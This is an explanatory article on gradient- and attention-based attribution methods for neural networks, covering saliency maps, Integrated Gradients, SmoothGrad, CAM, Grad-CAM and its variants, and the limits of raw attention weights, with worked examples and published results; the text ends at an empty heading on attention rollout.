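# Gradient- and attention-based explanations of neural networks, and how far they carry over to other architectures

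## What is an attribution map, and which parts of a model does it read?

An attribution map is a set of scores that measure how much each part of one input to a neural network contributed to one output. The parts are pixels or small square patches in an image, and words or pieces of words in a text. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the input. They also use the terms saliency map and sensitivity map, whose meanings vary slightly from paper to paper.

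Attribution maps are used because a neural network's output comes without an explanation. The network passes numbers through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the outputs are right often enough. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, point out that a person can inspect the few coefficients of a linear regression, while a deep network has millions. An attribution map is an attempt to recover something like those coefficients for a single decision. In one practical use, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer they need. Their maps showed that the name "charles" was a trigger for the yes-or-no type, presumably because of an accident in the training data.

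Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the network computes a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The photograph then has a thousand attribution maps, one per score. The "cat" map gives every pixel, including those on the dog, a number for its part in the cat score. The "dog" map gives the same pixels different numbers. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) uses such images to compare methods. It computes a map for each of two classes, scales both to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other, so that a method which separates the animals produces one colour on the cat and another on the dog.

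Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) warn in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that an attribution map describes the classifier and need not match human intuition or even fall on the object. If a network recognises cats by the sofas they lie on, a correct map for "cat" marks the sofa. The absence of something can also count as evidence. In their example of a handwritten 3, part of the evidence is the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have ink.

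### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A filter's output is also called a channel, so a layer with 1,024 channels produces 1,024 feature maps. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers. The grids usually get coarser and the patterns more complex with depth, from edges and colours up to body parts and whole objects.

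At the end the network has to turn a stack of grids into class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a simple design for this. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps by its mean, and a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the means:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at grid location $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of locations, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$. The last grid is small, measuring 7 by 7 in GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Zhou and colleagues adapted. The formula does not hold for networks such as VGG and AlexNet, which put several fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the scores.

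A transformer processes its input as a set of vectors called tokens, with no built-in spatial grid. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$ and turns each patch into a token. With $P = 16$, a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 tokens. The model adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch and whose final state goes to the classifier. A transformer language model uses word pieces as tokens and outputs a score for every possible next token.

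Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key. The result is the attention matrix. Each token has a row of positive weights that sum to one, and it receives the average of all tokens' values, weighted by that row. Each layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own matrix. The Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one image produces 144 attention matrices, each with 197 rows and 197 columns.

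Attention is only one of the routes through the model. After each attention step, the layer adds the token's old state back to the new one (a residual connection), and a small network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection. A token can therefore carry forward information that appears in no attention matrix. Attention also has no built-in bias towards nearby patches. Each layer of a convolutional network works on local surroundings, but in the vision transformer any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, so the token at a patch's position may soon hold a good deal of information about the rest of the picture.

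### The score behind the map

Both kinds of network finish with one raw score per class or next token, the logit. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Most of the methods below start from the logit because a class's probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of other classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for avoiding the probability when generating artificial images that a network would score highly for a chosen class. The same problem affects attribution maps, since a map of the cat probability mixes evidence for the cat with evidence against the dog.

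Probabilities also flatten out near 1. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two inputs are added and the sum passes through a sigmoid, a curve that levels off at 1. If the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the output. If the second is also 100, each contributes 0.25, although the first input has not changed. The first input's contribution to the raw sum is 100 in both cases. Researchers still sometimes use probabilities, as Sundararajan and colleagues did when they explained a translation system through the probabilities of its output words.

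### From gradient to map

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for every number in the input. If raising one pixel's red value by a hundredth raises the cat logit by three hundredths, the slope for that value is 3. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the output to the input.

Simonyan and colleagues turned this directly into a map. Close to a given image, they reasoned, the network behaves roughly like a linear model, and in a linear model the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. The plain gradient map is

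$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel. To get one score per pixel they kept the largest of its three colour values. Text needs an extra step, since nobody can raise a word by a hundredth. There one takes the gradient with respect to the vector that represents the word and combines the results into a single number.

A slope is a measure of sensitivity, and this is where the main disagreement begins. Samek and colleagues object that partial derivatives show what change would make an image more or less like a car, which is different from what in the image speaks for a car. Someone who wants the second thing wants the score divided up among the pixels. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ the division is obvious, because each input contributes its weight times its value. Input×Gradient carries that product over to networks:

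$$M_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. It tends to give sharper maps than the plain gradient, though Smilkov and colleagues suspect that some of the sharpness comes from edges in the photograph itself. They also note that if black has the value zero, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

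Both formulas share a deeper problem, which shows up with a single variable. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ climbs from 0 to 1. After that it stays flat. Now take the input $x = 2$. The output is 1, and it would be 0 if $x$ were 0, so $x$ is responsible for everything. But the function is flat at 2, so the slope is 0 and the plain gradient gives $x$ no credit. Input×Gradient gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, which is no better. The function has saturated, and the same can happen in a real network once there is so much evidence for a cat that a little more or less makes no difference.

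Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets around this by collecting slopes along the way. One first picks a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient over the whole line and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

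$F$ is whichever output one is explaining. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half, and $x$ gets a score of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness, which one can use to check the arithmetic. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, although their translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

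Integrated Gradients requires the user to choose a baseline and a path from it to the input. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball disappears here as well. The path also affects the result. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the example being explained. Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, gives all the credit to the first input. An older rule from economics, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

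The paper that introduced integrated gradients argued from a list of axioms that the method is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of axioms that single the method out within a class of attribution methods. The mathematical case for the method is therefore fairly sound, but it holds relative to a baseline input, which someone still has to choose.

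SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint. Plain gradient maps are speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a human eye. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the slopes themselves jump about at very small scales. They moved an image a short way in a random direction, so short that a person could see no difference and the network still classified it correctly, and the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

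$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values worked well on their network, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye because there was no ground truth. They could not rule out that the speckle in the plain maps accurately shows what the network does, in which case smoothing would hide it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some of the noisy copies also fall outside the valid range of inputs and add their own noise to the average. In a simple experiment, as many as 12.6 percent of the copies fell outside the range.

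SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the one-variable example, with $x = 2$ and noise at 20 percent of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6 percent of the samples land below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.006. SmoothGrad can be combined with Integrated Gradients by averaging Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made those maps look more coherent too.

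### What a method needs to see

All four formulas need nothing from inside the network except the gradient at the input. Some other methods need less than this, and others need much more.

| What the method needs | Methods | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Perturbation methods, which cover or alter parts of the input and record the change in output | Any model that accepts altered inputs |
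| Gradients at the input | Plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Any differentiable model whose weights are open |
| Internal activations | Grad-CAM (feature maps and their gradients), layer-wise relevance propagation (activations and weights of every layer) | Models with a suitable grid of features, or with a propagation rule for every layer |
| Attention matrices | Attention rollout, attention-based relevance propagation (which also needs other internal quantities) | Transformers whose attention matrices are available and have the right form |

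Everything below the first row requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, activations and gradients. In principle, someone who can see only the model's outputs could estimate the input gradients by slightly changing the input numbers one at a time, but a 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 of them, and each would need a separate run. Perturbation methods need fewer runs because they alter whole regions, but they still need many per image.

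Methods that use more of a model's internals run on fewer models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tried 13 methods on eight image classifiers, one convolutional network and seven variants of the vision transformer. The perturbation and gradient methods ran on all eight, as did Grad-CAM once the researchers had arranged the transformers' patch tokens into a grid. Attention rollout and a relevance method for transformers ran on only one of the seven variants, because the other six have no single attention matrix that links a class token to all the patches. A method that runs on a model can still produce a poor map.

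Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different wiring, and the gradient at the input is then the same for both. Sundararajan and colleagues built such a pair and showed that layer-wise relevance propagation gave the two networks different maps. They consider this a defect, but that seems less clear if the aim is to find out how a particular network arrived at its answer, since the wiring is part of how it did so.

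### Two common measurements

Researchers compare maps mostly by numerical scores, and two procedures are common. In a perturbation test, researchers remove parts of the input in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and record how the class score falls. Samek and colleagues replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, 100 regions per image, and averaged the drop in score over all steps and images. A larger average drop counts as a better result for the map.

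The pointing game uses labelled objects instead. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) take the highest point of a map for a given class and count a hit if it lies within 15 pixels of an object of that class. The score is the share of hits in each class, averaged over the classes.

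## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) multiplies each feature map of one convolutional layer by a weight derived from gradients, adds up the results, and lays the resulting grid over the image. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses the same weighted sum but takes its weights directly from the classifier. Many later methods build on these two. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such maps and reports that most of the methods differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they use, and how they test the result.

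### Class activation mapping

CAM applies to the pooled classifier described above, whose class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps. An average is itself a sum, and one can do two sums in either order:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}\Big)$$

The left side averages each feature map over the grid and then weights the averages, while the right side applies the weights at each location before averaging. The inner sum $M_c(i,j)$ is the class activation map. Its average over the grid equals the class score, so each entry multiplied by $1/Z$ is that location's exact share of the score. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced CAM, pooled with a plain sum, which removes the constant. They also set the classifier's bias term to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

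The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image. In a photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part, although both came from the same feature maps.

This works only if the network ends in a pooling layer followed by a linear classifier. AlexNet and VGG do not, so Zhou and colleagues replaced their fully connected layers with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer and these two layers, then trained the result further on 1.3 million images. VGG's classification error rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9. The map also explains the rebuilt network rather than the original, which is a more basic problem than the lost accuracy for anyone who wants to understand an existing network.

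### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* to produce maps of this kind without modifying the network. In the pooled classifier, the weight $w_k^c$ measures how strongly the score for class $c$ responds to channel $k$. Other networks have no such single number, but the gradient of the score with respect to the channel's activations also measures how strongly the score responds to them. The method works as follows.

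1. Put the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one.
2. Backpropagate the logit $S_c$ to that layer. This gives a slope $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every location in every channel.
3. Average the slopes of each channel over the grid to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

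4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative totals by zero:

$$M_c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.

Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Covering patches of the image one at a time and rerunning the network for each produces similar-looking maps but takes far more computation.

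A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and suppose that the averaged slopes are 0.5 for the first channel and −1 for the second:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 1\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The top left corner counts for the class and appears in the heatmap, while the ReLU sets the bottom right corner, which counts against the class, to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes. To see those regions instead, one can reverse the sign of all the slopes, which here gives a map with a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, since removing the marked regions should make the network more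 confident in the class.

The final map omits the evidence against the class, because the ReLU sets negative entries to zero. If the network in this example ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, its class score is the sum of the entries before the ReLU, which is $2 - 2 = 0$. The evidence for and against the class cancels out in the score, but the heatmap shows only one bright corner.

Rescaling also hides the size of the score. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial images, but it also means that a clean, bright map for a class is not evidence that the network gave the class more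 than a negligible probability.

### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

If the network ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, Grad-CAM gives back the CAM map. Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ enters the score only through the average of its channel, so its slope is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The slope is $w_k^c / Z$ at every location, so its average, $\alpha_k^c$, is also $w_k^c / Z$, and the weighted sum is the CAM map divided by $Z$. The rescaling at the end removes this constant. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which Zhou and colleagues did not use.

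Many well-known classifiers, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. A Grad-CAM map at their last convolutional layer, taken before the ReLU, divides the score exactly among the grid locations. The gradient adds something only in other networks or at earlier layers, where the division is no longer exact.

### What the spatial average loses

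Grad-CAM can produce a blank map for a class with a positive score, because it averages each channel's gradients over all locations. Suppose a layer has one channel with activations of 3 and 1 at its two locations, and the classifier after it has no pooling and gives the locations weights of 1 and −1. The score is $3 - 1 = 2$, and all the positive evidence is at the first location. The gradients are 1 and −1, which average to 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 0.

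The opposite error can also happen. Suppose the activations at the two locations are 1 and 3, and the classifier's weights are 2 and 0. The score is again 2, and all of it comes from the first location. The average slope is 1, so the map is $(1, 3)$, which is brightest at the second location even though that location has zero weight in the classifier.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe the general problem. Once each channel has a single weight, its contribution to the map must have the same pattern as the feature map itself, or that pattern with all signs reversed. If the slopes call for making one location stronger and another weaker, or for flipping the sign of just one of them, the average wipes this out. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own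 slope:

$$M_c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. In the two cases above, HiResCAM gives $(3, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$. Both maps sum to the score of 2 and show the evidence at the correct locations.

This works whenever a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, because the score is then a sum of weights times activations, plus a bias. The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so HiResCAM computes the terms of this sum and adds up those at the same location. This is Input×Gradient from the previous section, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and it is exact for the same reason that Input×Gradient is exact in a linear model.

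The guarantee is limited for the same reason. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. In a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM comes with a guarantee. So the guarantee goes beyond CAM only for networks with one fully connected layer and no average pooling, and Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with that structure for their main experiments. The guarantee also applies to locations on the last convolutional layer's grid. Each location combines information from a wide patch of the image, and the proof does not cover how that information is combined.

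On PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each map and the locations the model used. Their reference was the HiResCAM map, which the proof shows to be the locations used, so HiResCAM scores 0 for every class by definition. Grad-CAM's map differed from the reference for all 20 classes in both networks, with distances between 0.63 and 3.03.

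For 250 pairs of an image and a class, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for size, shape and focus on the named object. For most classes, the workers more often found the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and better focused. For "dog", 71 percent of the answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14 percent the HiResCAM map. For "potted plant", the result was reversed, at 22 and 68 percent. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. On the ResNet variant, the shared area was 31.8 percent of the combined area, against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM.

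Grad-CAM, the less exact method, thus looks better and finds objects better. Draelos and Carin do not count this in its favour, because a correct map need not fall on the object. In their chest scan examples, Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have rejected the network for a fault it did not have. These are two selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

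### The original evidence for Grad-CAM

Much of the evidence in the original paper concerns how well Grad-CAM locates objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used the localization task from ILSVRC-15, a 2015 image recognition contest. The task is to name an object and draw a box around it. They kept the parts of each map above 15 percent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the top-1 figures below, only the network's first guess counts, while in the top-5 figure it is enough for any of the first five to be right.

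| Method | Network | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM | VGG-16, rebuilt with average pooling | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM clearly beats the plain gradient map, but its lead over CAM doesn't show that it localizes objects better. A box counts only if the label is also right, and the network rebuilt for CAM gets fewer labels right. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the figures imply that Grad-CAM placed the box well in about 62 percent of cases and CAM in about 64 percent. In the top-5 column, CAM leads even without this adjustment. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it works without changes to the network, with little or no loss in localization accuracy.

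Selvaraju and colleagues also tested variants of Grad-CAM, using a simpler procedure in which the standard version had a top-1 error of 59.65 percent. Removing the ReLU raised the error to 74.98 percent. Taking the maximum slope of each channel instead of the average made little difference, at 59.96 percent. Ignoring the signs of the slopes lowered the error to 58.19 percent, which is odd because Grad-CAM is supposed to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their explanation is that most of these images contain only one kind of object, so a map can do well on the test without telling classes apart.

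They changed the pointing game for a related reason. The usual game only tests maps for objects that are in the picture, so it doesn't penalize a method for producing a "bird" map when there are no birds. In their version, each method produced maps for the network's top five guesses and could reject a guess if the map's maximum was low. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58 percent of cases, compared with 60.30 percent for a contrastive form of excitation backpropagation, the method for which Zhang and colleagues had devised the game.

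#### The human studies

For their studies with people, Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, which gives a sharper picture than the coarse heatmap. It combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient map that, at every ReLU on the backward pass, lets through only positive gradients at units that were active. Guided Backpropagation shows fine detail, but its pictures for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. This keeps the fine lines inside the region that Grad-CAM selects, so a map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

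The first study tested whether people could tell which class a visualization was for. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made a visualization for one of them, and asked 43 workers on Mechanical Turk which of the two it showed. The study used 90 image-class pairs, and each visualization received nine ratings. The workers were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM was a real improvement, but its accuracy was still fairly modest.

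In the second study, 54 workers saw one picture from AlexNet and one from VGG-16 for the same photograph, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 is more accurate, but the study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could judge only by the pictures. They favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people judge which network to trust. That may be right, but most of the effect appeared without Grad-CAM, and the workers may have preferred the network with the tidier pictures. Two networks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

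Guided Grad-CAM has since lost some credibility. Draelos and Carin cite work showing that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They also cite randomization tests that Grad-CAM passed, but in which Guided Grad-CAM produced convincing images for networks with random weights.

#### Agreement with occlusion, and a biased classifier

One of the original tests compared the maps with the network's behaviour instead of the position of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, ranked the patches by how much the class score changed, and compared this ranking with the one in each map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM scored higher than the older methods, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak, so the map, the occlusion test, or both miss much of what drives the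 class score.

In the paper's most persuasive result, Grad-CAM maps led researchers to correct a biased classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent. The maps only led them to suspect the bias, which the count and the retraining confirmed, so the conclusion does not depend on the maps being exact.

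### Weights without gradients

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object to using gradients as weights because gradients can vanish when a unit saturates, and because a channel with a large weight may matter little to the class score. In one example, they masked the image with each of three feature maps in turn, leaving only the region marked by that map visible. The map around the animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021) but raised the class score the least.

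Score-CAM turns this check into the method. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network on the result. The weight of the channel depends on how far the class score rises above the score for a baseline image:

$$C_k = f_c(x \odot H^k) - f_c(x_b)$$

Here $H^k$ is the enlarged and rescaled feature map, $x_b$ is the baseline, and $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$. The weighted sum and the ReLU are unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that when $f_c$ was a logit, the map for "cat" on a picture of a dog and a cat covered both animals, but when it was a probability, the map covered only the cat. A class's probability also depends on the scores of other classes. That is a reason to avoid probabilities elsewhere, but it is useful here because the probability of "cat" falls when evidence for the dog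 remains visible.

In 2,000 images, Wang and colleagues hid the half of the pixels that the map ranked lowest and measured the percentage drop in VGG-16's confidence. The average drop was 31.5 percent for Score-CAM and 47.8 percent for Grad-CAM. The gap is large, but the test rewards maps whose regions score well on a masked image, and Score-CAM chooses its weights by scoring masked images. Score-CAM also has to run the network once per channel, or 1,024 times for a layer with 1,024 channels.

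*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) removes feature maps inside the network one at a time, leaving the image unchanged, and weights each channel by the effect on the class score. On VGG-16, with only the top 30 percent of pixels visible, confidence fell by an average of 38.85 percent for Ablation-CAM and 43.36 percent for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, with the top 20 percent visible, the drops were almost the same, at 31.01 and 31.70 percent. These results fit the algebra above well. ResNet-50 has only a linear classifier after the pooling, so removing a channel lowers the logit by exactly its weight times its average activation, and the gradient already contains the information that ablation would provide. VGG-16 has hidden layers between the pooling and the final linear layer, so the gradient can be misleading. Other variants, such as Grad-CAM++, keep the gradients and combine them differently.

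### Captions and answers

Grad-CAM needs only a convolutional layer and a number that can be differentiated with respect to that layer's activations, so it also works on systems that produce text about images. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a captioning model that passes the output of VGG-16 to a recurrent language model, an older kind of network that writes one word at a time. They computed the gradient of the caption's log probability with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations. For a caption about a man and a pizza, the heatmap highlighted both but not a woman standing nearby, whom the caption did not mention.

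In visual question answering, the system picks from a list of about a thousand answers, each with its own score, so Grad-CAM can make a map for each answer. When one model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the map for "red" highlighted the lower red part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. These maps agree only loosely with where people look. Across 1,374 question-image pairs, their rank correlation with human attention maps was 0.136, compared with zero for random maps.

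Another example shows how easy it is to read too much into a map. A model built on AlexNet answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting. The map did not cover the ball, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model had guessed from the context. That may be right, but this model has fully connected layers between the feature maps and the answer, and in such a network the averaging can blank out a location that contributed to the score. Covering the ball and asking again would help show whether the model had used it.

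### What the method assumes

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose units still correspond to places in the image. Fully connected layers mix all places together, so the last convolutional layer is usually the latest one it can use. In VGG-16, that layer has a 14 by 14 grid, with one cell for every 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a program that outlines objects, it missed thin bicycles, and they suspect the coarse grid was the cause. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their units respond to small local patterns, and the maps got steadily worse at earlier layers. The patch tokens of a vision transformer correspond only loosely to places in the image.

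Grad-CAM also needs informative gradients at that layer. Desai and Ramaswamy show photographs for which VGG-16's output for a class has saturated and Grad-CAM highlights objects of other classes along with the correct one. If the gradients are all zero, the map is blank no matter what the image contains. HiResCAM has the same weakness because it multiplies by the same gradients.

Finally, one number per channel has to fairly summarize how the rest of the network uses that channel. The summary is exact with average pooling, but poor when the network treats the same pattern differently in different places, for instance if blue counts for "beach" at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom. Users can check this with almost no extra computation, because the second step of Grad-CAM already computes the slope at every location. If the slopes within the important channels vary widely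 or change sign, averaging discards that variation, and a HiResCAM map made from the same numbers will look different.

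## Do attention weights by themselves explain a prediction?

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but it computes attention matrices on every run, and the simplest way to get a map is to use those weights directly. For an image classifier with 196 patches, one takes the class token's row in the last layer, averages it over the heads, drops the class token's own entry and arranges the remaining weights in a 14 by 14 grid. The result, called a raw attention map, needs no backward pass, and the same method works for the words of a text.

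### What a single weight leaves out

An attention weight is the share that one token's value vector has in the average another token receives, in one head of one layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s vector after the value and output transformations. What token $j$ contributes is the product, so a long vector can make up for a small weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the arithmetic: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as the full weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

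BERT, a language model that reads a whole passage at once, gives a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences and found that when the separator's attention weight is large, the vector it multiplies, $f(x_j)$, tends to be short (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator contributes little. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. They propose measuring the length of the product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone.

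Because a length is never negative, this correction still can't tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. Suppose a model has a single attention head whose output goes straight to a linear classifier, and the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.2 and patch 2 a weight of 0.6. The "push" in the table is how much a patch's vector would add to a class score if its attention weight were 1.

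| | Attention weight | Push on "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Push on "dog" | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Patch 2 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

The attention map is brightest on patch 2 for every class, even though that patch is the main evidence for the dog and counts against the cat.

Real transformers also have many layers. By the last layer, the token at a patch's position contains information from other patches, so attention to that token is partly attention to those patches.

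### Attention rollout and attention flow

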